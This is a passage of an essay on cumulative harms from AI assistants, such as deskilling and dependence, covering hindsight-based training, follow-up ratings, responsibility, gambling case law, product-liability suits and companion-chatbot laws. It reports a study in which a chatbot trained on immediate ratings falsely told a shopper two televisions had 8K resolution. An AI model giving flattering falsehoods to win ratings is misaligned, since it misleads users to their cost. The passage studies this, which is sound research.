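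One proposal is to vary conditions that ordinary tests hold constant, such as the order in which a user reveals information, the breaks between sessions and whether the assistant remembers earlier ones. Tests with simulated users can help show how an assistant behaves under these conditions, but they can't show that a person would become dependent, because a simulated user has no life outside the conversation to neglect.

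Their warning that repetition alone doesn't prove harm applies here, so evaluators can't just count messages. A person who asks a hundred questions about Spanish grammar may be learning Spanish. Li and colleagues would also match the amount of testing to the product, so a tool for one isolated task would need much less testing than a personal adviser people consult for years.

### Rating with the benefit of hindsight

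If ratings come too early, one remedy is to show raters the outcome before they rate. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to do this with simulated outcomes, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

They start from what the person gets out of the period after the conversation. If the conversation ends at time k and the effects last for N more steps, the person's utility is

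U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), summed from t = k to t = k + N

Here sₜ is the state of the world, aₜ is what the person does, and r is how good that is by the person's own preferences. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number up to 1 that gives later effects less weight. Two averages of U then matter:

- The foresight value is the utility a person expects, given what they believe after talking to the AI. Ordinary RLHF relies on this.
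- The hindsight value is the utility that a separate model of the world predicts. The AI's reply needn't be among the things that model takes into account.

By making people too optimistic, an AI can raise the foresight value but not the hindsight value, because its claims don't affect the prediction of how things will turn out.

In the main experiment, a chatbot advised simulated shoppers on three products. The chatbot could see all the products' features, but the shoppers couldn't. A language model played the shopper, made a choice and learned how it had turned out. It then compared two such interactions and picked the better one, and Liang and colleagues trained the chatbot on those preferences. For comparison, they trained a second chatbot on preferences given before the shopper learned the outcome. As training went on, shoppers rated the second chatbot more highly but made worse purchases.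 In one example, it told a shopper who needed an 8K television that two of the options had 8K resolution, when none did.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of the two chatbots. They gave a score of 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product, less for a more expensive suitable product, 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. They measured regret by whether buyers chose to return the product.

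| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

Before people knew the outcome, they rated the two chatbots almost equally, so those ratings alone gave no reason to prefer the honest one.

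This is good evidence that later ratings can fix a fault that early ratings hide. But the fault was a false statement in one answer, and the regret came from one purchase. If we showed the programmer the outcome of one function, they would learn that it worked and approve of it again.

One could simulate a year instead, but this would be difficult. In the definitions above, the person stops talking to the AI at time k and then acts, so the definitions would have to change to allow a year of further requests. The simulation would also need an estimate of how quickly skills fade, which researchers haven't established. If it assumed that skills don't fade at all, raters with full hindsight would approve of every function. The choice of γ also matters, because a discount of 1% a day shrinks a loss a year away to less than 3% of its size.

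Even a perfect simulation would be little use for comparing single responses, because a rater would see no difference between two years that differ by one function out of five hundred. To see the harm, the rater would have to compare a year of one habit with a year of another. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complicated processes with many stages will need a more adaptive form of their method.

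### Asking people again later

Researchers can use real outcomes instead of simulating them. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension called BITE that prompts people to rate a conversation with a chatbot, then prompts them again once they may have acted on it. If someone discusses a holiday with ChatGPT and later opens a booking confirmation email, the extension detects that the email and the conversation share a topic and many words. It then shows the conversation again and prompts the person to say whether they would now rate it differently.

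Eight people used it for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them a second time, on average about 44 hours after the first rating. When people changed their minds, they usually became more critical. Trust ratings fell in 32 of the 40 cases where they changed, and accuracy ratings fell in 20 of 23. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's answer, then learned that the policy had been repealed.

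The study is too small to prove much. Of the five qualities with a reported test, only trust changed by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.045). If the five tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about a fifth of the time. Being asked twice may also make people more critical, and one participant said it did. The study is most useful as a demonstration that such data can be collected from everyday use.

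As built, the extension wouldn't ask the programmer about the function, because it follows up on nine topics, including travel, shopping and homework, and its instructions put ordinary coding under "other". If it did ask two days later, the function would still work, so the programmer's answer probably wouldn't reveal the problem. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that two weeks probably under-represents slow, cumulative change.

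A longer delay wouldn't be enough by itself, because each follow-up question is about one conversation. Someone can stand by every answer and still regret their use of the assistant over the year as a whole. Finding this out would require asking about the whole period, for example whether the person would rather have used the assistant less since spring.

Another option is to learn from what people do. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) proposes that a model could predict a user's next action and check the prediction against what the user then does, such as buying something, editing the output, repeating the request or cancelling. Politeness doesn't distort actions, and a returned product reveals a problem the buyer couldn't have seen at first. But the programmer's next action was always to ask for another function, which a satisfied user would also do.

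### Dividing a late result among many replies

Even if a developer learned, months later, that a person regretted the total, it would still have to turn that into a signal for individual replies. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to approach it, from cheapest to most expensive.

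The easiest method is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as whether it invites the user to consider another person's point of view. For example, suppose someone keeps asking for reassurance about a possible romance. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply, but weeks of such replies can delay an honest look at the situation. Scoring replies on whether they help the user tolerate uncertainty would favour something other than this reassurance each time. This could prevent harm that arises only from many replies together, provided that someone has first shown that the score predicts users' later well-being.

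A costlier approach trains a value model to predict the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation. Each reply can then earn the change in that prediction. If the predictions are v₀ at the start, v₁ after the first reply and so on, the rewards add up correctly:

(v₁ − v₀) + (v₂ − v₁) + … + (vₙ − vₙ₋₁) = vₙ − v₀

In principle, each reply in a year of requests could be scored by how much it changes the predicted chance that the person will be glad of the year. When the scores are added, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the difference between the last prediction and the first. Suppose a thousand replies lower the predicted chance from 80% to 40%. The average reply lowers it by 0.04 percentage points, far less than the likely error in any one prediction. Random errors would tend to cancel over enough people, but a consistent error in the value model wouldn't.

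The most demanding approach is to compare whole trajectories and prefer those that end with less regret. It resembles RLHF, except that the rater chooses between two trajectories instead of two replies. For the Spanish letters, it would compare 90 with 80 and give the right answer. Only this approach, of those discussed here, measures the sum directly, but it needs people to report how things turned out for as long as the harm takes to appear.

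Anderson and colleagues want these methods for an optional mode for advice about people's lives. They think immediate preference is still a reasonable objective for coding. Writing functions is the kind of work where an instant rating seems most trustworthy, so the programmer would be left with an ordinary assistant.

### Delay, privacy and the wrong kind of loyalty

Companies replace their models faster than long-term results arrive. Nie and colleagues went through 15 versions between January 2024 and September 2025, or about one every six weeks. By the end of a year-long follow-up, the version being studied would have been eight or nine versions out of date. The results could still be useful if they concerned a habit that new versions share, such as always giving a complete answer.

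It is also hard to know what caused a result. The programmer may have changed jobs, slept badly or used three other AI tools during the year. Denton and colleagues list this among the main reasons long-term evidence rarely reaches the people who train models. Random assignment would solve much of this problem. A company could give some users an assistant that writes every function and others one that sometimes offers to let them try, then compare the two groups after six months. The company would only need to know which assistant left people better off. The comparison wouldn't identify a harmful response, but there may not be one if the harm comes from many responses together.

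Companies already run short experiments of this kind. Nie and colleagues compared new versions of Meta's characters with old ones by randomly assigning users to one or the other for seven days. They measured engagement, and the best versions raised its breadth by up to 8.8% and its depth by up to 19.4%. The raters whose choices trained the preference model had also ranked replies by how engaging they were. A week is much longer than a single rating, but engagement would rise whether people were enjoying themselves or becoming unable to stop.

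Following people for months also means keeping records about them. Li and colleagues warn that concern about trajectories mustn't become an excuse for unlimited surveillance, since an assistant's records can include details of someone's health, marriage and job. Limiting Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts protected the people in them. As a compromise, Gebreegziabher and colleagues used an extension that kept browsing records on the person's own computer and asked permission to share only the records from between a conversation and its follow-up. Most participants were comfortable with this, but three of the eight wanted finer control, such as approving individual pages.

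A randomised comparison might need less than that. To learn which of two assistants people regret using, a company needs to know which one each person used and how they later answer a few questions. It doesn't need to read their conversations, though it would have to rely on people who agree to answer.

The easiest long-term measure to collect is whether people keep coming back, but using it could make matters worse. Denton and colleagues describe this happening with recommender systems, the software that chooses what to show people on social media and video sites. Designers first optimized these systems for clicks and likes. When they saw that these measures were poor guides to what people wanted in the long run, many switched to "long-term value", which in practice usually meant retention, or continued use. The switch often failed to reduce problems such as addiction, and sometimes made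 them worse.

The same could happen with assistants. If success is measured by retention, the programmer who can no longer work alone counts as a success because they return every day, while someone who used an assistant to learn Spanish and then stopped needing it counts as a lost customer.

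## Is an AI that did only what was asked responsible for the result?

The programmer who can no longer work alone could reasonably ask who is responsible. They requested every function, the AI wrote the functions, and a company trained the AI to write them and charged for the service.

Calling someone responsible for a result can mean that they caused it, that they deserve blame for it, or that they ought to stop it happening again. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van and a careful driver hits him. The driver caused the injury but isn't to blame, and the person best placed to prevent another may be a council official who can put up a railing.

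The programmer, the AI and the company all helped cause the programmer's loss. The AI is a poor candidate for blame, and the company deserves blame only if it knew, or should have found out, what its product was doing to people. But the company has the best chance of preventing another year like this, because it can compare thousands of users.

### Who caused the loss?

A common test for whether something caused a result is whether the result would have happened without it. By this test, all the functions together caused the programmer's situation at the end of the year, but no single function did, since the programmer would have ended up in the same situation without it.

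The programmer's requests pass the same test, since the assistant wrote only what was requested. So does the company's decision to train an assistant that supplies complete functions. We therefore can't use causation to decide who should be held responsible for the result.

Li and colleagues regard responsibility in such cases as shared. Users make choices, but a service influences the options they see and the feedback they get, and things can go badly even when both pursue reasonable goals. A person's next request may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies. In January the programmer asked for functions to save an hour, but by December they were asking because they couldn't write one, partly as a result of the earlier help.

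### What would make an AI blameworthy?

We usually blame someone only if they had some control over their action and knew, or should have known, what it would lead to. So we don't usually blame a sleepwalker for breaking a vase, or a host for serving nuts to a guest who never mentioned an allergy. Many philosophers add that the person must be able to recognise moral reasons and act on them, which is why we don't seriously blame a toddler for biting.

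An AI is to blame for the programmer's year only if it could have seen that the functions were adding up to something the programmer might regret. An assistant with no memory of earlier conversations couldn't have seen this, because the four-hundredth request would look like the first. One with memory could have counted the requests, though it still wouldn't have seen the programmer struggling to work alone.

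To be responsible, the AI would also need to understand why the loss mattered. Current models can explain fluently why people mind losing a skill, but philosophers disagree about whether that amounts to recognising a reason. Some think blame makes sense only for a being that can feel guilt or resentment. The AI would also need a real opportunity to act differently. If its training had strongly favoured complete answers, it's hard to say that it had one, although upbringing shapes people too and we still blame them.

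Even if a future assistant met all these conditions, blaming it wouldn't clear the company. If a delivery driver carelessly knocks down a cyclist while working, the cyclist can usually claim against the driver's employer.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", because their makers can't predict what they will do and so can't fairly be blamed for it. The programmer's assistant doesn't raise that difficulty, because it did exactly what the company built it to do. The company may not have predicted the effect on the programmer, but we can ask whether it should have looked for it, as we do when a drug company fails to predict a side effect.

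### Did the programmer agree to this?

The simplest defence of both the AI and the company is that the programmer wanted every function. The legal maxim for this is *volenti non fit injuria*, meaning that someone who consents to a thing isn't wronged by it.

In *Harm to Others* (1984), the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished harm as a setback to someone's interests from harm as a wrong done to them. A boxer with a broken nose has had a setback, but his opponent hasn't wronged him, because the boxer agreed to the fight. The maxim concerns only wrongs. So the programmer's consent shows at most that nobody wronged them, and they may still be worse off in December.

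The answer depends on what the person consented to. Suppose a patient agrees to ten X-rays over a year, each ordered by a different doctor for a good reason. If nobody explains that radiation doses add up, the patient hasn't agreed to the total dose. Likewise, a programmer who asks an AI for hundreds of functions agrees to each one, but nobody has asked whether they would accept losing the ability to write one themselves.

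Sometimes, though, agreeing to each part amounts to agreeing to the whole. Someone who orders six glasses of wine in an evening can't complain that they only agreed to one more glass each time, because adults know how drinks add up. The programmer's case is less clear, because everyone knows that unused skills fade, but even researchers don't know how quickly a programmer's skills do.

Feinberg's later book *Harm to Self* (1986) helps with such cases because it treats voluntariness as a matter of degree. Ignorance makes a choice less voluntary, and the more serious or permanent the possible harm, the more voluntary the choice should be before other people treat it as settled. A quick request is ample consent to having one function written, but much weaker consent to losing a skill that took ten years to learn.

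Consent is a better defence if the assistant warned the programmer several times and they carried on. Even then, knowing about a risk isn't quite the same as accepting it. In *Smith v Baker*, an English case from 1891, a man was drilling rock in a railway cutting while a crane swung stones over his head, and one fell and injured him. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that continuing to work despite knowing the danger didn't by itself mean he had agreed to bear the risk.

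A programmer who says "not this week, there's a deadline" may also know the risk without having accepted it. But the man in the cutting could have lost his job by objecting to a danger his employer had created, while the programmer could have written the next function by hand. If they understood the warnings and still preferred to save the time, it's hard to see how anyone wronged them, though they may regret the year.

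### Can a thousand harmless acts be harmful?

The company could also say that no single function did any noticeable harm. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers, each with one victim and a switch that he turns a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference any single turn makes, but after a thousand turns he is in severe pain. Each torturer has clearly done something terrible, and it would be absurd for him to defend himself by saying that no single turn made a noticeable difference.

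Parfit then changed the method so that each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought the torturers acted just as wrongly as before, since an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do great harm.

If one assistant wrote all the functions, it resembles a torturer who makes every turn of the switch on a single victim, and it is a very poor excuse that each step was small. But it may be misleading to speak of one assistant, because the company may have replaced the underlying model several times that year, and each conversation may have started with no memory of the last. The help would then have come from something more like a thousand separate helpers who each turned the switch once.

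The company, however, was involved throughout. It kept the programmer's account open and decided how each new version would respond. So the smallness of each step might excuse a particular model or conversation, but it is a much weaker excuse for the company.

The victims in Parfit's example hadn't asked for anything, and the torturers meant to hurt them. The example shows only that small steps can add up to a serious wrong. Whether it is wrong at all to write functions for a willing adult depends partly on what kind of helper the assistant is.

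### Mentors, shopkeepers and doctors

Liu and colleagues open their paper with a mentor who explains, step by step, how to solve a student's coding problem. The student keeps returning with new problems, until the mentor realises that the student is learning to rely on help rather than to code. The mentor then sits the student down to talk about practice and persistence. We would think less of a mentor who noticed the student's reliance and said nothing, even if the student was pleased with the help.

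But a mentor's job is to help the student learn, and the programmer hadn't asked to learn anything. If a shopkeeper sells the same customer a ready meal every evening for a year, and the customer forgets how to cook, few people would say the shopkeeper had failed in any duty, even if the shopkeeper had noticed the habit. The customer knows at least as much about the situation as the shopkeeper does, and might resent a remark about it.

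When a doctor renews a prescription for sleeping pills every month, each renewal may be reasonable, and the patient wants it. But if the patient ends up unable to sleep without the pills, the doctor can't excuse this by saying the patient asked for every packet. The doctor had the records, knew far more than the patient about the possible effects of long use, and had accepted responsibility for the patient's health.

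Bookmakers' responsibility is harder to judge. They can see every bet a customer makes and may recognise a dangerous pattern before the customer does, but they profit from the betting and haven't agreed to look after anyone.

| Helper | Can see the pattern? | Knows where it may lead? | Has taken on the person's long-term interests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shopkeeper | Roughly | No better than the customer | No |
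| Doctor | Yes, from records | Much better than the patient | Yes |
| Bookmaker | Yes, from the account | Often better than the customer | Only if a promise or the law requires it |

An AI company can see the pattern in a person's requests if it looks, and it is better placed than anyone to learn where that pattern leads. It can run the kind of randomised comparison described earlier, whereas a single programmer who has slowed down can't be sure of the cause.

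Whether a company has taken on responsibility for people's long-term interests depends largely on how it presents its product. A company that sells a plain coding tool looks like a shopkeeper. One that advertises a tutor, a coach or a friend invites people to trust it more like a mentor.

The lawyer Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For a habit that people understand, that will usually be the user, who can stop using the AI. For a slow effect that nobody can detect from one person's experience, it is more likely to be the company, though the company may have to search for the effect. As Li and colleagues observe, a failure is easier to assign to a team when it has left a clear record, and a fading skill leaves hardly any.

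### Bookmakers and casinos in court

Courts have often had to decide whether a business must protect adults from the sum of their own choices, because gamblers sue to recover their losses. Courts have mostly ruled against the gamblers.

Graham Calvert began betting by telephone with the bookmaker William Hill in May 2006. According to the New Law Journal's *Law reports* (2009), he asked the company that June to exclude him from telephone betting for six months because he had a serious gambling problem. The company agreed but failed to enforce the ban, and he lost about £2 million in the second half of the year.

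In the High Court, Mr Justice Briggs ruled that William Hill had no general duty to protect customers from the consequences of their gambling, even those it knew to be problem gamblers, The Irish Times' *Gambler loses case against bookmaker* reported. The company's policy on responsible gambling did not create such a duty either. But because it had agreed to Calvert's request for a ban, it owed him a duty to use reasonable care in enforcing it, according to WLR Daily's *Calvert v William Hill Credit Ltd* (2008).

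William Hill had breached that duty, but Calvert still lost. The law firm Olswang's *Calvert v William Hill Credit Ltd* explains that the judge thought Calvert would have ruined himself anyway. The Court of Appeal agreed. According to WLR Daily's report that December, William Hill's duty was to stop him from placing telephone bets with it, not from gambling altogether, and the court couldn't ignore the ruinous bets he would probably have placed with other bookmakers.

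An AI company could make the same argument, since the programmer could easily have switched to another assistant. In the earlier model, the programmer loses about 1,000 hours overall by delegating 500 tasks. Suppose there is a 60% chance that they would have switched if this assistant had stopped writing functions. A court that asks what would probably have happened would award nothing. But stopping would still have saved the programmer about 400 hours on average, so the company had a good reason to consider it.

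The argument would also excuse every company. If five companies sell equally good assistants, each can truthfully say that the programmer would have gone to a competitor, even though the programmer would have kept the skill if all five had acted. That is a reason for a rule that binds every company. In Britain, all licensed gambling websites must now exclude anyone who registers with a scheme called GAMSTOP.

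In a more recent English case, the customer never asked for a ban. Lee Gibson lost over £1.4 million on Betfair's betting exchange between 2009 and 2019, and argued that Betfair should have recognised his problem and stopped him. The law firm Wiggin reports that the trial judge called his claim "doubly exceptional", because it would have required a company to prevent a purely financial loss that he had brought on himself. The judge found that Betfair had no duty to prevent the loss, and wasn't satisfied that stopping him would have helped, since he would have gambled just as much elsewhere.

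In *Lee Paul Gibson v TSE Malta LP (t/a Betfair)* (2025), the Court of Appeal upheld the finding that Betfair neither knew nor ought to have known that Gibson was a problem gambler, because he had hidden his problem, shown evidence of his wealth and repeatedly said that he was comfortable with his gambling. The court didn't decide the questions of duty and causation. The trial judge had accepted that identifying a problem gambler from data alone would have been very difficult at the time, but the Court of Appeal said that whether it can be done today is a different issue.

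That last point matters for AI companies, which can analyse far more than a list of bets. Most of their users also have no reason to hide how they use an assistant. But a betting account shows heavy losses, whereas a coding assistant's records would show a programmer getting plenty of work done.

Gibson's case also shows that a regulator can make a company watch for harmful patterns without making it pay for every loss that follows. Betfair's licence required it to have policies for dealing with customers whose behaviour suggested a gambling problem, a duty that concerns a pattern of bets. But under the Gambling Act 2005, breaking the licensing code doesn't by itself entitle a customer to damages.

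The Australian gambler Harry Kakavas based his claim against Crown on exploitation. Between June 2005 and August 2006, he bet $1.479 billion at baccarat in Crown's Melbourne casino and lost $20.5 million. He said that Crown knew he was a problem gambler and lured him with rebates on his losses and the use of its private jet. Mondaq reports about 30 alleged jet trips.

By the time the case reached the High Court of Australia, Kakavas's main argument was that his urge to gamble left him unable to make worthwhile decisions in his own interests while he was gambling. He lost in *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne Limited* (2013). The judges unanimously decided that he could make rational decisions in his own interests, and noted that he had sometimes chosen not to gamble at all. They also found that Crown hadn't knowingly victimised him.

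Kakavas was in effect asking the court to give more weight to what he wanted away from the gambling table than to what he chose at it. Someone who decides at midnight not to open a chatbot, then opens it at two in the morning, could make a similar argument, and the court's answer would count against them too. But the court only had to decide whether Crown had taken unfair advantage of Kakavas, not whether his gambling was good for him or whether somebody should have arranged things so that he could stop.

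If Crown wasn't liable to Kakavas, a programmer would have little hope of recovering lost hours from an AI company. The programmer does have a better argument in one respect, because a gambler learns of each loss almost at once, while someone who delegates code may not notice the loss for months. Calvert's case suggests that a company that agrees to a user's request for a limit may have a duty to enforce it, which would help people who know in advance that they want one.

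### Suing over the design

Plaintiffs in the United States have recently had more success challenging a product's design than particular uses of it. Under product liability law there, a design can be defective if it creates a foreseeable risk that a reasonable alternative would have reduced. This approach suits harms that build up over many uses, because a plaintiff can blame a feature present in every use without identifying which use did the damage.

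On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she became addicted to social media as a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The jury awarded her $6 million. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict that the companies were liable for designing their services to be addictive (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Both companies have appealed (NewsRadio WFLA, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026).

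In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, ending a trial that had begun the week before. It also accepted changes for children using Instagram and Facebook, including a hard cap on daily time, pauses during use and no push notifications during school hours (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The payment is about one month of the company's 2025 revenue. The changes may matter more, because a daily cap limits total use whatever the child is looking at.

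A second Los Angeles trial was due to test claims about features such as endless scrolling, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media addiction*. The trial never got past jury selection. Meta settled first, as Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reports, and Snap settled in early November. Settlements set no precedent, so other companies can't learn from them which designs are unlawful.

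A court has also allowed a claim of this kind against a chatbot company. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her teenage son, who had used Character.AI. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app itself rather than ideas the chatbot expressed. The ruling allowed arguments about a chatbot's design as well as its particular replies, but it didn't establish that the design was defective.

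An assistant that does only what people ask is harder to criticize in this way, because the programmer requested every function, while an endless feed shows people items they never requested. The criticism would be stronger if the assistant ended each reply by suggesting something else it could do, because the company would then be prompting some of the requests.

A plaintiff would also need to show that a safer design was practical. The hint-giving tutor in the Turkish school trial is some evidence of this for students, but nobody has produced similar evidence for experienced programmers. American courts also seldom award product liability damages for purely financial losses, so a programmer who had lost only time would probably get nothing even if the design was defective.

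### Rules for companion chatbots

Legislators have started to regulate chatbots that people use for companionship. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires companies offering AI companions to have a procedure for responding when users express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The companies must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours during a continuing interaction.

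California's law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and similarly requires companies to have a procedure for conversations about suicide. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them, at least every three hours during a continuing interaction, that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. People injured by a violation can sue. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted features that encourage excessive use, such as rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that part.

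China's internet regulator went further in draft rules for humanlike AI services, published in December 2025. The draft tells companies not to design their services to create emotional dependence or replace human company. It would require them to assess how dependent users are becoming, step in when they find signs of addiction, and suggest a pause after two hours of continuous use.

| Case or rule | What it addresses | Single outputs or the pattern? |
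|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict | Addictive design | The pattern, through features present in every use |
| Meta's settlement | Children's daily time, pauses and notifications | The pattern, measured mainly by time |
| New York's law | Replies about suicide or self-harm; reminders that the chatbot isn't human | Single conversations, with a timer for long ones |
| California's law | Replies about suicide or self-harm; break reminders for minors | Single conversations, with a timer for long ones |
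| China's draft rules | Signs of dependence; design goals; long sessions | The pattern, and also single sessions |

A timer is easy to enforce, but it can miss harm that builds up across many sessions because it measures only one session at a time. A Californian teenager who talked to an AI companion for two hours and fifty minutes every night for a year would spend more than 1,000 hours on it, and no reminder to take a break would be due.

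The Chinese approach comes closer to addressing the problem, but it requires a company to study someone's behaviour and mood over time to judge whether they are becoming dependent. This raises the same privacy problem as long-term research. The company, not the user, would also decide what counts as too much, so a contented user might have to put up with interruptions they would never have chosen.

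None of these rules would have helped the programmer, because they don't cover a coding assistant that writes one good function at a time in ten-minute sessions. California's law excludes chatbots used only for purposes such as technical assistance, New York's covers systems designed to simulate a humanlike relationship, and China's draft is about emotional interaction.

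## What could an assistant do without overruling the person?

The law gives the programmer little protection, so it would have to come from the assistant or the company behind it. The gentlest measures leave every decision with the programmer. Stronger ones may suit people who want to stop and can't, but they are easiest to justify when the person asked for them in advance. The table lists six options, from least to most intrusive.

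| What the assistant does | What it must know | What it costs the user | Which trouble it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks once what the person wants to stay able to do | Nothing beforehand, but it must keep the answer | A couple of minutes | Deskilling, dependence |
| Shows people their own pattern of use | How often they ask, when, and for what | A glance, perhaps some unwelcome news | Dependence, early compulsive use |
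| Offers a hint before the answer | Whether they want to learn this task | Time and effort on each task | Deskilling |
| Holds people to a limit they set earlier | The limit and their use so far | Some freedom on the day | Compulsive use, deskilling |
| Adds a pause | The time, or the length of the session | An interruption | Compulsive use |
| Declines | That they are better off without the help | The help itself | Compulsive use, if they asked for this |

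### Asking and showing

In January the assistant could have asked, "Is there any part of this work you want to stay able to do alone?" The programmer could have answered without knowing how fast skills fade, because the question is only about what they would mind losing. Someone who codes just to pay the rent might say "none of it", and the assistant could then write every function.

One such question takes about two minutes. Asking before each of 500 functions would take nearly 17 hours, and the programmer would soon dismiss the question without reading it. But a single answer goes out of date, for instance when the programmer changes jobs, so the assistant might ask again once or twice a year.

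It could also show the programmer a monthly count, such as 38 of 40 functions written by the assistant. In the melioration experiments, people resisted a tempting option much better when the screen showed its penalty as a number. The effect may be small outside the laboratory. The economist Hunt Allcott found in 2011 that American households cut their energy use by only about 2% after receiving letters that compared it with their neighbours'.

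A count of requests also doesn't show how much skill the programmer has lost. To measure that, they could write one function a month without the assistant and time it, since the assistant can't see how long they take unaided. In the earlier model, a programmer who had delegated everything else would see the time rise from 4 hours towards 7. Malouf learned something similar by accident, from a coding test.

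Counts are harder to interpret when the concern is isolation. Someone who has discussed their sister with a chatbot forty times may be avoiding her or working hard to get on with her.

### Hints, for people who want them

OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025, which leads students through a problem with questions and hints. Anthropic and Google offer similar modes. Hints worked in the Turkish school trial, but there the researchers chose which students got the hint-giving tutor. Someone in study mode can switch it off and ask for the answer, and most people who had a chatbot in Liu and colleagues' second experiment used it mainly for answers. A study mode will therefore probably be most useful to people who already want to learn.

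That might be enough for a programmer who said in January that they wanted to stay in practice. Anderson and colleagues propose letting people choose among three roles. A "concierge" does the task, a "collaborator" thinks it through with the user, and a "coach" challenges the user when it matters. A coach would have to give a short reason for pushing back, and the user could overrule it. The proposal is for advice about people's lives, but the programmer could also use it, choosing a concierge for routine scripts and a coach for the core of the app. They would need to be able to switch quickly, because someone who chose a coach on Monday may need a concierge when the app crashes on Wednesday.

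The Turkish tutor was the same underlying model as the ordinary chatbot with different instructions and information, so a fairly shallow change worked, at least for a few sessions of school mathematics. Liu and colleagues argue that "surface-level interventions" can't make AI support people's long-term abilities, and that developers must rethink how these systems collaborate with people. They may be right about years of use.

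### Limits, pauses and refusals

Suppose the programmer asks the assistant in January to leave every fourth function to them. The earlier model shows what this would achieve. If they delegate a share p of their tasks, and lost practice adds up to k hours to a task, their average time per task in the long run is

(1 − p)(4 + kp) + p(3 + kp) = 4 + (k − 1)p

With k at 3, delegating everything takes 6 hours a task and delegating three-quarters takes 5.5, so a limit of three-quarters saves about 250 hours over 500 tasks. But each time the limit applies, the programmer spends 6.4 hours writing a function by hand that would have taken 5.4 with the assistant's help. The limit looks like a mistake every time it applies, which is a good reason for the programmer to get help keeping it.

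People sometimes want such help, as the screen-time limits in the 2020 social media experiment showed. Binding limits can also help, though most people won't choose them. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance they would forfeit if they failed a nicotine test after six months. Only 11% accepted, but everyone offered the account, including those who declined, was on average 3 percentage points more likely to pass than smokers who weren't offered it. If the account helped only those who opened one, it worked for roughly three in eleven of them.

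Suggesting a break requires less of people. In August 2025, OpenAI began showing reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions, which users can dismiss. Some evidence on similar messages comes from online gambling, where Michael Auer, Doris Malischnig and Mark Griffiths (2014) studied a message that appeared after 1,000 consecutive slot machine games. Nine times as many players stopped at that point as before the message was introduced, but the number was still small.

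If someone opens a chatbot at two in the morning after deciding not to, a one-minute wait before the conversation starts might help them more than a reminder two hours in. Neither would help the programmer, whose sessions last ten minutes and who doesn't want to stop.

Declining the request is the most intrusive option. A mentor who withholds a solution is usually teaching someone who wants to learn, but the programmer may have a customer waiting. If the programmer can override the refusal by asking again, it is only a pause; otherwise, the assistant has taken the decision away from them, and they will probably switch to another assistant. Refusing to talk to a lonely person is worse, because it removes some company without replacing it.

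### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a person's reliance on Claude is acceptable if they would endorse it on reflection. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to give that support while also caring that the person has other sources of it. But Anthropic's announcement of the constitution also described Claude as treating users "like intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". Claude therefore has to guess what people would think on reflection while still taking their word about their own lives.

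OpenAI has more recently changed its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. The 2025 version called the assistant "fundamentally a tool" and aimed to maximise users' autonomy as far as was safe and feasible (OpenAI, 2025). The current version, dated 29 October 2026, rests on five values, including human agency, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An assistant that writes every function respects the programmer's freedom to use a tool as they like, but may leave them less able to act for themselves.

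In the new Spec, OpenAI also wants its model, GPT, to consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences or a chance to think (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). If someone is about to send an angry email, for instance, GPT can mention that they might regret it and help them reflect. But OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". GPT may predict what the user would decide, but it mustn't act as if they had already made that decision.

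OpenAI therefore treats expected regret as a reason to speak up, and leaves the decision to the user. Anthropic judges the reliance itself by whether the user would endorse it on reflection, which seems to give Claude more room to change how it helps. With the programmer in March, an assistant following either approach would probably mention the two hundred functions and then write the next one.

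It is less clear what should happen in May, or how a model would detect the pattern at all. Unlike the angry email, a single act that its sender may regret by morning, none of the programmer's functions looks like a mistake even a year later. The programmer's case is difficult, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases, because several considerations already settle the answer in each.

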